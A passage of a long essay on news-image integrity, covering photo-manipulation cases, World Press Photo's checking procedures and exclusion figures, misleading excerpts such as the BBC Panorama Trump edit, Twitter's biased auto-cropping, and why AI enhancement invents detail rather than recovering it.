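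The Associated Press applied the same reasoning in January 2014 to Narciso Contreras, a freelancer who had shared a Pulitzer Prize for pictures of the Syrian civil war. He had removed a colleague's video camera from the lower left corner of a photograph of a rebel fighter taking cover, and he told AP's editors himself months later. AP cut ties with him and took his pictures out of its public archive, although it agreed that the corner had little news importance. It also reviewed nearly 500 of his other photographs and found no further alterations.

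### Pictures from outside the newsroom

All of these people worked for the organisations that punished them, or had entered a contest and accepted its rules. The Princess of Wales had done neither. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of her with her three children, and within hours AP, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Getty Images told their clients to stop using it. Their editors had noticed inconsistencies, including a break in the edge of Princess Charlotte's sleeve. The next day the princess apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing.

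The agencies held the palace's picture to the same standard as pictures from their own staff. A tidied sleeve would not matter in most family portraits, but it mattered here because the princess had been out of public view since surgery in January, and people were looking at the picture for evidence of how she was. Once they knew that someone had edited it, they could not tell how much had been changed, and the palace did not release the original. AFP could not dismiss the princess as it could a staff member, but its global news director said that the palace was no longer a trusted source.

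### How World Press Photo checks its entries

The most systematic enforcement takes place at the World Press Photo contest, and it grew out of a mistaken accusation. Paul Hansen won the top prize in 2013 with a picture of a funeral procession in a narrow alley in Gaza. Critics claimed it was a composite, so the organisers asked experts to compare it with the raw file. One of them, Eduard de Kam, found that Hansen had lightened some areas and darkened others but had not moved any pixels, The Local reported. Hansen said he had processed one file three ways and stacked the results, according to Popular Photography's *Experts Confirm “Integrity” of 2013 World Press Photo Award Winner*. He kept the prize. From 2014 the organisers asked for capture files before awarding prizes instead of after a controversy.

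Once the late-round entrants have sent in their files, the two independent analysts compare them with the entries as follows:

1. They load the contest entry and the capture file into Photoshop as separate layers, then resize and align them. Switching back and forth makes a missing object appear and disappear. Photoshop can also combine the layers so that only the differences stand out.
2. They compare the two histograms, which are charts of how many pixels have each level of brightness. If the entry's chart contains much less information than the original's, the photographer may have crushed detail into black or white. Sometimes the analysts lighten the capture file to see what was in its shadows, and then look for the same things in the entry.
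3. They examine both images at full size, one image pixel to one screen pixel, because shrinking a picture to fit the screen can hide a small repair.

These steps come from World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?*. Under the same guidance, an entrant who changes content can lose all their other entries. The penalty for heavy toning is lighter. If the jury rejects one heavily toned picture from a story, the remaining pictures may still compete as single images. In 2014, by contrast, one altered image disqualified a whole story.

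Photographers used to have more chance to explain themselves. In the 2016 and 2017 contests the organisers gave anyone the analysts had flagged 36 hours to reply and showed every reply to the jury. At least five of the seven jurors had to vote to exclude a picture for toning. Cloning cases needed little debate, and the photographers often apologised. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) reports that the foundation then began excluding clear cases of cloning automatically, without asking the photographer. A second exclusion brings a five-year ban, which four people had received by then. In 2026 the organisers contact entrants only if the analysts have technical questions, and give them 24 hours to answer.

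Dropping the right of reply was reasonable for cloning, because no explanation, not even "I sent the wrong file", could have made an altered picture eligible. Dropping it for toning would be a mistake, because the photographer may know something about the light that the file doesn't show.

### How many entries fail

The figures are most useful when they separate content changes from toning. The shares below exclude entrants who failed to send their files.

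| Contest | Entries checked | Out for content changes | Out for toning | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 125 | No breakdown | No breakdown | 8% |
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22, plus 4 for changes of hue | 17–19% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |
| 2019 | Not given (files requested for 440) | 32 photographers | 2 photographers | – |
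| 2020 | Not given (files requested for 341) | 27 photographers | 6 photographers | – |
| 2021 | Not given (files requested for 316) | 36 photographers | 1 photographer | – |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 | 29 | 27% |

The 2014 percentage comes from the British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. Murabayashi (2014) gives the count, ten of about 125 entries, in *This Contest Winner Looks Like a Movie Poster (And That’s Good)*.

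Reports differ on the share of entries rejected in the penultimate round of the 2015 World Press Photo contest. TIME quoted the foundation's managing director, Lars Boering, as saying that the jury had rejected 20%, while Poynter (2015) gave 22%. The foundation's own count, in *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), probably explains the gap. Twenty entries were excluded for their editing, and two more because the photographers did not supply their files. So many sports stories were excluded that the jury awarded only two prizes in that category instead of three.

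TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016) reported that 16% of 174 finalists were excluded, seven for cloning and 22 for processing, though those 29 entries make up nearly 17%. The foundation's report lists another four exclusions for changes of hue. If those are additional to the 29, the share was 19% and the contest had barely improved. World Press Photo (2017) found much the same overall a year later.

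From 2019 to 2021 World Press Photo counted excluded photographers instead of entries, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate. Content changes were the main reason for exclusion in all three years. Its *Technical Report 2019 Photo Contest* (2019) reports that 32 photographers were excluded for content changes and two for toning. The gap was narrower in the *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) and widest in the *2021 Technical Report* (2021), which reports 36 and one.

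World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024) lists 29 exclusions for toning and nine for cloning, a reversal of the earlier balance. The jury removed two of the 29 entries for heavy use of an AI denoising tool. The organisers say that at its maximum setting the tool adds new information to the picture.

Toning exclusions ranged from under 3% of checked entries in 2018 to about 21% in 2024, while content exclusions stayed between 4% and 13%. The numbers are small, and photographers' habits and software changed over those years, but a jury decides the toning cases, and the jury changes. The foundation remarked in 2016 that juries seemed to be getting stricter about colour. The outcome for an entrant who darkens a background therefore depends more on who is judging than it does for one who alters the content.

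These percentages don't measure how often newspapers print doctored pictures. The entrants knew that their pictures would be checked, which should lower the rate, but several told the organisers that they had submitted versions prepared for gallery shows, which would raise it. Most of the cloning was tiny, and some of it almost exactly repeated the examples of what not to do in the foundation's own video. Gary Knight, who chaired the 2014 jury, called that year's edits "materially minute but ethically significant". He said one photographer could have got the picture honestly by bending his knees a bit more.

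Because the deletions were small, the foundation inferred that the photographers had not intended to mislead anyone about what the pictures meant. This is probably true of most of them, but size is weak evidence of intent, since someone who did want to mislead would also prefer a small edit.

### Is dismissal out of proportion?

Contreras's case divided people because the edit was so slight. Adam Weinstein argued at Gawker that the original picture was no more representative of the Syrian war than the altered one. Had the video camera lain a few inches to the left, Contreras could have cropped it out and no editor would have objected, so it is hard to see why its position should have decided whether he kept his work.

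Writing on the photography site ZoneZero in 2003, Pedro Meyer defended Schneider and Walski on broader grounds. He said Schneider's changes were no larger than the variations between one printing press and another, and that no one could have misread the pictures because of them. He accused newspapers of making photographers scapegoats when the papers themselves had accepted the military's terms for "embedded" photographers in Iraq and routinely cropped pictures and ran them out of context to suit a headline. Meyer thought the profession should hold photographers to the truth of the story they tell and let them choose their tools.

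Meyer is unconvincing about Schneider, because it is hard to blame the printing press for people vanishing from a picture. He is right that an unaltered photograph can mislead more than an altered one, and that newsrooms rarely dismiss anyone for a misleading caption. That is a good reason to be stricter about captions, but it doesn't make cloning harmless.

One argument for a bright-line rule, which leaves no room for judgement, is that compliance is easier to check. Anyone with the original and edited files can see whether Contreras removed a video camera, but editors could disagree about whether the removal mattered. A rule that banned only deceptive deletions would leave that decision to the photographer, who is usually alone in the field with a deadline and has an obvious interest in deciding that a deletion is harmless.

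The line also protects trust in pictures that nobody checks. Readers of AP's Syrian coverage cannot see the capture files, so they have to rely on a general promise. They can understand "We never remove anything", and rivals can test it, but "We remove only what we consider unimportant" would make readers wonder what was missing from every picture. Violations also damage trust among photographers. After Walski's dismissal, Johnston found colleagues wondering aloud how many others had done the same and got away with it.

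In the University of Georgia's *Call Me Stodgy, I Guess*, Mark Johnson answered Weinstein's point about cropping with the usual reason, that a crop invents nothing. He also disputed that editors would have refused the picture with the video camera in it. In some 25 years in news, he wrote, another journalist's presence in the frame had never affected his decision to run a picture. If so, Contreras risked his career to fix something that wasn't a problem. Johnson called for zero tolerance, writing "you lie, you're out of work."

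This is a strong defence of the rule but a weaker defence of the penalty. A newsroom can ban every deletion and still punish some more severely than others. The *Observer* suspended Schneider the first time and dismissed him the second, and World Press Photo excludes an entry before it bans a person. The best argument for immediate dismissal is deterrence. Editors miss most small edits, so a mild penalty would not deter many people.

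Deterrence works badly on someone who has already made the edit and is deciding whether to admit it. Contreras told AP what he had done, and the agency treated him much as Reuters had treated Hajj, who had altered war pictures and then offered an excuse about dust. Another freelancer who had altered one picture could reasonably conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. The result of an archive search is a better guide to the penalty than the size of the edit. Searches turned up 79 altered pictures in Detrich's case and no others among the hundreds that AP reviewed in Contreras's, yet AP still cut ties with him. A newsroom could withdraw the picture, publish the original, search the archive, and only then decide about the photographer, as the *Bee* did with Patrick.

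### What enforcement depends on

To detect an altered picture, editors need something to compare it with. Sometimes they get it by luck, as when rival newspapers had photographed the legs that Detrich erased. Walski and Hajj gave themselves away by duplicating parts of their pictures, which a more careful forger would avoid. The *Observer* stopped relying on luck after 2003, and its written rules require photographers to hand over their original files for editors to review. Outsiders still could not check the files themselves. When Poynter asked for Schneider's raw files, the paper refused, comparing them to a reporter's notebook, although it had released 16 of them to the photographers' association.

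Where no such source exists, an investigation can end without an answer. In 2017 Ramin Talaie, a photographer living outside Iran, accused Hossein Fatemi of staging pictures in a prize-winning series about the country. Six of the 23 photographs he questioned were in the winning entry. Capture files could not help settle whether the pictures were staged. World Press Photo hired Santiago Lyon, a former director of photography at AP, who interviewed Fatemi, Talaie and five people with direct knowledge of how Fatemi had made the pictures. A panel decided that the evidence was insufficient, and Fatemi kept his prize. The decision was fair on the evidence, but outsiders could not check it because the foundation had promised the witnesses confidentiality and did not publish the interviews.

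Someone also has to be responsible for checking the pictures. Hajj sent 43 of his directly to Reuters' global desk instead of through an editor in Beirut, according to Reviewed's *Reuters fires freelance photographer for doctored images*, and the agency later promised tighter editing, particularly of pictures from the Middle East. An editor in Beirut might have known what the smoke looked like that day. In Los Angeles and Charlotte, a named editor who could be reached by phone could take the complaint, question the photographer and explain the decision to readers.

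Finally, the penalty has to deprive the photographer of something the editor controls, such as a job, a prize or access to an agency's clients. World Press Photo can take back a prize after the ceremony. Under its *2026 Contest Judging Procedures*, anyone with evidence can challenge a winner in writing. The foundation can then appoint independent fact-checkers and put their report before a panel of four: its executive director, the chairs of the global jury and the regional jury concerned, and a specialist lawyer. The panel has to be unanimous to disqualify a winner, and if it cannot agree, the executive director decides. The foundation publishes a statement either way and removes a disqualified entry from its website.

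## When does an accurate excerpt mislead?

World Press Photo's analysts can spot an erased foot by laying a contest entry over its capture file. This comparison is much less useful for a crop, because every crop removes edges and leaves everything inside the new frame unchanged. The codes limit cropping to unimportant material, but what counts as unimportant depends on what the viewer wants to find out, and comparing pixels can't settle that. An editor can therefore follow a rule against altering content and still mislead viewers by leaving out the part that matters.

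### Knives at the edge of the frame

On 31 May 2010 Israeli commandos raided the *Mavi Marmara*, a ship carrying activists towards Gaza, and people soon disagreed about whether the passengers had been armed. Reuters distributed photographs of the raid from IHH, a Turkish group on board. According to Ynet's *Reuters crops out knives, blood from raid photos*, Reuters had cropped at least two of them, cutting out a knife in an activist's hand and a pool of blood. The Associated Press distributed the same pictures uncropped, which allowed the blog Little Green Footballs to compare the two sets.

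Reuters replied that its staff in Istanbul had cropped the edges as they normally would. In a statement quoted in Amateur Photographer's *Reuters blasted for dagger photo crop*, Reuters said the staff had "inadvertently" cropped out a dagger and that it sent out the full pictures when it realised. Two weeks after the raid, Reuters had admitted to one crop but had not addressed the other, according to iMediaEthics' *Reuters called out for editing two photos of attack on Mavi Marmara*.

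An accident is plausible, since the knife was in a bottom corner and picture desks routinely trim corners, but it is a less convincing explanation for two pictures than for one. Either way, the response was mild by the agency's own standards. Four years earlier, Reuters had withdrawn every photograph by Adnan Hajj over two altered ones. RFE/RL observed that the flotilla case would have looked less sinister than Hajj's if only one picture had been cropped, because something had been removed instead of added. In one respect the crops were worse, because they removed direct evidence on the main question in dispute, whereas viewers of Hajj's smoke picture were still right to think that Israel had bombed Beirut.

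The cover of *The Economist* for 19 June 2010 shows how little the editing method can matter to the reader. It illustrated the BP oil spill with a picture of Barack Obama alone on a Louisiana beach, looking down. In Larry Downing's original Reuters photograph, Obama was standing with Thad Allen, a Coast Guard admiral, and Charlotte Randolph, a local parish president. iMediaEthics' *The Economist Photoshops Obama BP Cover Photo* reports that the magazine cropped Allen out, removed Randolph digitally and darkened the picture. Emma Duncan, the deputy editor who made the decision, said that removing Randolph was not meant to make a political point, according to the Huffington Post (2010).

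Kobre Channel's *Big cheese doesn't stand alone* (2010) called the crop "routinely acceptable" and the deletion "highly questionable", which is how most newsroom codes would judge them. Yet both edits changed the story in the same way. A crop could have removed Randolph too if she had been elsewhere in the frame, and the same is true of the video camera in Contreras's picture.

### Two sentences, fifty minutes apart

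Broadcasters can't adopt the rule that a news picture must show a single moment, which Brian Walski lost his job for breaking. A seventy-minute speech does not fit into a documentary, so they routinely join separate passages.

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, made by the independent company October Films. It included about twelve seconds of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, given shortly before his supporters stormed the Capitol. Viewers heard him tell the crowd that they would walk to the Capitol and that he would be there with them, "and we fight. We fight like hell."

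*Splicing and dicing the BBC's reputation* (Carne, 2025) compares the BBC's clip of Trump's speech with the full speech. Every word in the clip was Trump's, but the editors joined his remarks about walking to the Capitol to his remarks about fighting, and swapped the order of two phrases. The remarks about walking come about a fifth of the way through the speech, in a passage where he says that the crowd will cheer on members of Congress and go to the Capitol "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard". The remarks about fighting come some 8,000 words and more than 50 minutes later.

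The BBC's editorial standards committee discussed the edit in January and May 2025 and took no formal action, partly because few viewers had complained. In November a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the committee, leaked to *The Telegraph*. More than 500 complaints followed, and the director general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. In *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full* (BBC News), the chair, Samir Shah, apologised for giving the impression of "a direct call for violent action". Viewers could have checked the clip against the publicly available speech for a year, but hardly any seem to have done so.

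BBC News thought the edit was justified and the impression it gave was correct, and had wanted to apologise only for not marking the join on screen. Shah told MPs that such an apology was "necessary, but not sufficient", according to the transcript in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025). He was right, because a white flash at the join would have shown viewers that something was missing, but not that the missing part included a request to be peaceful.

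The claim that the impression was correct is more interesting, because many people do hold Trump responsible for the riot. Carne suggests that a film could have argued for his responsibility from his claims of a stolen election and his silence during the attack. But a clip of a speech is evidence of what the speaker said, and this one misled viewers about what Trump said. LBC reports that an earlier BBC programme, a 2022 edition of *Newsnight*, made a similar join by running Trump's line about cheering on senators straight into "and we fight".

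Trump sued the BBC in a federal court in Florida in December 2025, seeking $10 billion. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, whom Trump had appointed earlier that year, dismissed a claim about unfair business practices but let the defamation claim proceed, without ruling on its merits (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). Because Trump is a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the BBC knew its broadcast was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The BBC argued that it had only condensed a long speech. Kuntz said the edit was "not trimming around the edges but creating something different", and that the long gap between the two statements made it plausible that the BBC knew or should have known this.

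The BBC denies defamation, and press freedom specialists have doubted the strength of the case, according to CNN's *Trump’s $10B defamation lawsuit against BBC survives bid to dismiss it* (2026). Sanders (2026) reports in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* that Trump has until 22 January 2027 to give sworn testimony and that the trial date is 3 May. The BBC could win even if the jury finds the edit misleading, because Trump also has to prove the BBC's state of mind and that the edit damaged him.

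Trump has falsely claimed that the BBC used AI to fabricate his words. A forensic test for synthetic speech would presumably have found none in the BBC's clip.

### The rule of completeness

Courts have had to think about excerpts because lawyers pick the ones that help their side. When one party introduces part of a statement, the rule of completeness (Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence) lets the other party require the introduction of any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*).

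An amendment in force since 1 December 2023 closed a gap in the rule. Suppose a suspect tells the police, "I drove the van that morning, but I gave the keys back at noon," and the prosecutor quotes only the first half. A prosecutor may use a defendant's words against him, but if the defendant offers the second half in his own favour, it counts as hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and used to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, so before the amendment some could leave the jury with only the first half. The amended rule lets the jury hear the rest despite a hearsay objection.

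The amended rule also covers unrecorded spoken statements, while the old text covered only writings and recordings. The federal committee that drafted the change drew on court rulings that a party who misleads with part of a statement forfeits the right to object to the rest. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) reproduces this reasoning in its papers on the rule.

Two details of Rule 106 are useful to editors. The other side can have the missing material added, but the original excerpt stays in. The addition also comes "at that time", while the jury is still forming its view, which is better than a correction a year after the broadcast. The rule doesn't give anyone a right to the whole recording, only to the additions that fairness requires.

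One test of an excerpt is whether a fair reader would conclude something different after seeing the missing part. If so, the excerpt has a material omission, even if the remaining words or pixels are genuine.

An accurate excerpt misleads when a fair reader would draw a different conclusion from it than from the full source. Missing information isn't enough, because every omitted sentence would have told the reader something. What matters is whether the omission changes the conclusion the excerpt invites. A clip that shows what a politician thinks about tariffs can safely lose her jokes, but a clip that shows how she treats hecklers might need them. A fair reader is one willing to accept either answer, since no choice of excerpt can protect against someone who has already decided. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) recall an argument that selective editing,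 together with jurors' racial assumptions, turned the video of police beating Rodney King into evidence against King.

In court, an opponent with the full statement has every reason to object to a misleading excerpt. Newspaper readers have nobody in that role, so editors have to check for themselves whether an excerpt misleads before they publish it. Editors are not neutral judges of their own work, as the BBC's year of indecision shows, so it would be sensible to give the check to a colleague who has seen the whole source and did not make the excerpt.

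### Two hard cases

The *Panorama* clip is clearly misleading. The flotilla crop is harder to judge, because it still showed a real, wounded soldier, and the knife it removed does not prove much by itself. The full photograph doesn't show whether the activist brought the knife on board, picked it up in the galley or took it from someone during the fight, so a careful viewer shouldn't conclude from it that the passengers came prepared for battle.

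The crop still fails. Someone who saw only the crop could reasonably think the people around the injured soldier were unarmed, but the full frame shows a knife. The news centred on whether passengers had weapons, so any desk handling the picture should have recognised that the knife was important. Intent matters when an editor decides whether to discipline someone, but viewers get the same wrong idea whether or not the crop was deliberate.

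The other case is CBS's interview with Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, in October 2024. The interviewer, Bill Whitaker, suggested to her that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was not listening to the Biden administration. CBS broadcast one part of her answer on *Face the Nation* and a shorter, different part on *60 Minutes* the next day. Viewers of both programmes heard two different answers to the same question, and Trump accused the network of deceptive editing and sued.

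Harris's answer was 179 words long in the transcript, and *60 Minutes* used about 20 seconds of it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Transcripts show ’60 Minutes’ edited Kamala Harris’ remarks during interview*. Editors also cut another answer, about ending the war in Gaza, from 140 words to 56. CBS defended itself by saying that both clips came from the same answer and reflected its substance, and the transcript supports this. Max Tani, a Semafor reporter quoted in Mediaite's *CBS Releases Full Video and Transcript of Harris Interview*, found that *60 Minutes* had used the sentence directly after the one in the earlier clip, and he called both the same kind of non-answer.

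A fair viewer who then read the whole answer would find it longer but would not change their idea of Harris's policy, so the edit does not mislead about that. Critics complained that the cut made her sound more coherent than she had been, as in The New York Sun's *Newly Released Transcript of 60 Minutes Harris Interview Shows CBS Edited Answer*. That is probably true, and a voter who wanted to know how well she speaks without a script would have learned more from the full tape. But *60 Minutes* did not offer the clip as evidence of her fluency, and television editors tidy up most politicians' answers. The same cut would mislead in a programme that claimed to show how a candidate handles hard questions.

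CBS did itself more harm by withholding the transcript. The network published it only in February 2025, four months after the broadcast and under pressure from the Federal Communications Commission (Fortune, 2025). By then many people had assumed the worst about a mostly harmless edit. Paramount, which owned CBS, settled Trump's suit that July for $16 million, without an apology. When *60 Minutes* interviewed Trump later that year, it released the outtakes.

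### A machine that chose the crop

Software now chooses many excerpts, usually without an editor checking them. The best-documented example is the tool that Twitter used from 2018 to crop pictures for previews in people's feeds. It relied on a model of saliency, which is how strongly a part of an image tends to draw the eye. The model had learned to predict this from records of where people looked in photographs. It scored a grid of points across each picture, and the software placed the crop to include the highest-scoring point. If the scores on the left and right were nearly symmetrical, the software cropped to the centre.

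In autumn 2020 Twitter users noticed that when a picture included a white person and a Black person, the preview often showed only the white person. Yee and colleagues at Twitter tested this on celebrity portraits from Wikidata, a public database, which they sorted into four groups by race and gender. For each pair of groups, they joined a random portrait from each side by side and recorded which face contained the point the cropping model scored highest. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair. An unbiased model would have chosen each group half the time.

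| Pairing | Group favoured | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The last figure comes from the paper and the others from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The margin of error is about one percentage point, so even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

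Contrast may explain part of the preference, because most of the portraits had dark backgrounds, against which a light face stands out. When the researchers scored each portrait separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men reversed, although the preference for women remained. They describe this explanation as speculative. They also checked the complaint that the tool cropped to women's bodies. Among 100 full-length pictures of each gender, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

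The software turned a gap of a few points into an all-or-nothing choice because it always used the single highest score, even when two faces scored almost the same. Everyone who posted a given picture therefore got the same person in the preview. In one group photograph of AI researchers, using the second-highest-scoring location instead of the highest moved the crop from the bottom half of the picture to the top.

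Better balance between groups would not have made the previews faithful. The study counted who was cropped out, and a model could crop out every group equally often and still remove the person the story was about. Saliency is also a poor guide to importance. A model trained to predict where people look first might well have kept the wounded soldier's face and cut the knife in the corner, as the Reuters desk did. Yee and colleagues similarly object that the model has no access to the context that gives a crop its meaning.

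Twitter's researchers compared several replacements for its automatic photo cropping. Choosing at random among the points the model scored highly, in proportion to their scores, would vary who was cropped out but make previews unpredictable. Averaging the points could centre the crop on the empty space between two people. Letting the user pick a focal point gives full control but takes some effort, and showing the whole picture needs no model. In May 2021 Twitter took roughly the last option and began to show photographs of standard proportions in full on its phone apps, with an accurate preview for the person posting. It concluded that cropping is "a decision best made by people".

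### Clipping and recomposing

Twitter's old tool chose only which area of a still picture to show. Video clipping tools, which turn a long podcast, speech or council meeting into short clips for social media, also choose which moments to keep. A typical tool transcribes the recording, uses a language model to look for passages that would work alone, and extracts them. It may then crop the wide picture to fit a phone screen, following whoever is speaking. OpusClip, a popular service, gives each clip a "virality score", a prediction of how well it will do online.

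An excerpt can make sense on its own and still mislead. Suppose a podcast host reads out a critic's accusation in order to rebut it. The accusation is short and dramatic, while the rebuttal is slow and full of dates, so a tool that selects engaging moments may well end the clip before the rebuttal starts. The clip would then show the host saying something he doesn't believe. Cropping the video to fit a phone screen adds a smaller risk, because it can cut out a second person who is shaking her head. An AI summary can also omit the rebuttal, but it at least looks like somebody's account of the discussion, whereas viewers tend to take a clip as the discussion itself.

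Research on automatic highlights commonly measures whether a system picks the moments that human viewers rated most interesting. A system could score very well by choosing the accusation every time. A better evaluation would apply the completeness test directly by showing some people the clip and others the surrounding five minutes, asking both groups what the speaker thinks, and counting how often the answers differ. This matters most for clips that join separate passages, since a tool that removes the dull stretches between two good lines is doing what the *Panorama* editors did. A simple safeguard is to keep each clip to one continuous stretch and flag any clip that ends before the speaker's next "but". This would catch the crude cases, though not a qualification that comes fifty minutes later.

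Generative recomposition tools can fit a picture to a new shape without cutting anybody out, but they do it by inventing scenery, which news codes forbid outright. Google's Auto Frame, which arrived on its Pixel phones in 2024, suggests a new framing for a photograph and can fill in the space beyond the original edges. Other tools can move a person closer to the centre and paint over the gap. Passing the completeness test isn't enough to justify using such a picture, because the test covers only what an edit leaves out, and these tools also add things that were never in the source.

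## What does AI enhancement add to a picture?

Generative enhancement adds detail within the frame, wherever the camera recorded something too dimly, too small or too blurred to make out. People use it to read a number plate, see a face or just improve a dull phone picture. The result looks like a clearer version of the same photograph, but much of the new detail may come from other photographs used to train the tool.

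### Many sharp scenes fit one blur

A photograph blurs when light from neighbouring points of the scene lands on the same part of the sensor, which records only the total. For example, a white point (1) and a black point (0) might blur together into a reading of 0.5. The same points in the opposite order would also give 0.5, as would two grey points, so no calculation on the 0.5 alone can tell these scenes apart. In a real photograph, neighbouring readings mix some of the same points, which lets ordinary deblurring filters separate some of them. Noise and coarse pixels make the rest unrecoverable.

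A generative model makes up the detail missing from a blurred picture, based on its training on huge numbers of sharp pictures. Its output is one likely scene out of the many that fit the blurred picture. Fiorella, of the investigative group Bellingcat, gave CP24 (2026) the example of asking such a tool to remove a mask from a man's face. The tool can't recover his real face, so it "fills in the missing data" from pictures of other people.

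An enhanced picture can be easier to read than the original recording, but if the software computes it from the recording alone, it can't hold more information about the scene than the recording does. This follows from the data processing inequality. If X is the scene, Y the recording and Z the enhanced picture, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how far knowing the recording narrows down the scene.

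A model's prior, meaning what it learned in training, can still help to interpret the recording. If every plate in a country has a digit in third place, a model that has learned this can rule out the letter O there. This knowledge is real, but it is about plates in general, and a police officer could supply it too. The prior may even include the correct façade of a famous building, because other people have photographed it, but it won't include the plate of a car that nobody photographed clearly.

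### Looking real and being right

Engineers judge restored images in two ways. Distortion is how much the output differs from the true picture, which they can calculate if they made the degraded input from a sharp picture themselves. Perceptual quality is how much the output looks like a real photograph, whether or not it resembles the original. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that beyond a certain point a method can improve one only by making the other worse.

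They write distortion as E[Δ(X, Z)], the average of some measure Δ of the difference between the true picture X and the output Z. For perceptual quality they use d(p_X, p_Z), the distance between the statistics of real pictures and those of the outputs. When d is zero, nobody can tell restored pictures from real ones by looking. The trade-off is then a function:

P(D) = the smallest d(p_X, p_Z) that any method can reach while keeping E[Δ(X, Z)] ≤ D

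The function never rises as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion leaves more methods to choose from. The main result is that the curve generally doesn't start at zero. When the recording leaves the scene uncertain, the most accurate method usually produces pictures that don't look real. This trade-off remains when distortion is measured differently, though it tends to be milder for measures that capture similarity of content.

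For example, suppose a pixel must be either black (0) or white (1), and the recording and the prior together give a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0.

| What the software shows | Mean squared error | How often the pixel is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 every time | 0.24 | Always slightly off |
| 1 every time | 0.40 | 40% |
| A random draw: 1 with 60% chance, 0 with 40% | 0.48 | 48% |

If a pixel is white (1) with probability 0.6 and black (0) with probability 0.4, guessing 0.6 gives an average squared error of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24, the lowest possible. But 0.6 is a grey that the pixel cannot have, and a picture full of such greys looks blurred. Drawing white or black at random with those probabilities produces the right mixture, so the picture looks perfectly real, but the error doubles. Blau and Michaeli prove that any method that draws at random from the scenes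 that fit the recording, in proportion to their likelihood, has exactly twice the minimum squared error, so perfect realism never requires more error than that.

Always showing the likelier value gives a crisp picture and is wrong less often than the draw, but it makes every black pixel of this kind disappear. Blau and Michaeli demonstrated the effect by adding noise to a grid of 100 handwritten digits and blank squares. Software that chose the most probable image for each square returned more and more blanks as the noise increased. Their collection held 54,000 digit pictures and 5,400 identical blanks, so before the software took the noisy square into account, a blank was 5,400 times likelier than any one digit picture. A tool built this way would tend to erase unusual things.

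A method can also fall between the extremes. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for squared error that was proved in 2021: D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})². Here P is the output's remaining distance from perfect realism (the Wasserstein-2 distance), D* is the smallest possible error, and P* is the distance from perfect realism of the most accurate output. For the pixel, D* is 0.24 and P* is the square root of 0.24. Going halfway to realism means showing 0.8 or 0.3 instead of 1 or 0, which gives an error of 0.30. Going the rest of the way raises the error to 0.48, so the last part of the improvement in realism adds the most error.

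Developers choose where on this curve their tool sits. One common method is to train a model on a weighted sum of two penalties, one for inaccuracy and one for looking artificial, with the developer setting the weights. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarged pictures to four times their width and height, and none had both the lowest distortion and the best looks. Photo app users mostly want pictures that look good, so the developers of those apps have good reason to favour looks.

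In the simplest worked example, the trade-off became more severe as the noise increased. When a picture is only slightly soft, few different scenes could have produced it, so a tool can sharpen it without much risk. The risk is greatest with badly degraded pictures, which are the ones people most want to enhance as evidence.

### A blurred number plate

Suppose a blurred number plate has seven characters, each with two candidates whose chances are 60% and 40%, and that errors in different characters are independent. That makes 128 possible plates. A tool that draws one at random will show a sharp image, but all seven characters will be right only about 1% of the time. Choosing the likelier candidate each time raises this to 2.8%. Even if each character were 90% certain, the whole plate would be wrong more often than not. Averaging the possible plates would produce an unreadable grey smear,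 but it would not lead police to the wrong person.

A list of possible plate numbers with their probabilities would be more useful than any single picture. The police could then check the list against the car's colour and model. Other frames of the same video would help even more, since each one is a new measurement of the plate.

If a generative tool's output varies, running it several times is an easy check. The recording doesn't determine any character that changes between runs. A character that stays the same could still be wrong, because some tools return the same likely answer every time.

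### Clarifying and generating in court

In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defence offered an AI-enhanced video of a 2021 shooting for which Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder. The original was about ten blurry seconds of footage from a bystander's iPhone. The defence expert, a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training, enhanced it with Topaz Video AI. He admitted under cross-examination that he didn't know what videos the model had learned from, or whether it used generative AI. Resch's guide for defence lawyers, *When AI Invents the Pixels*, gives a full account of the hearing.

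Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, said the AI-enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the source. He also said the tool had added information, removed some, and altered shapes and colours.

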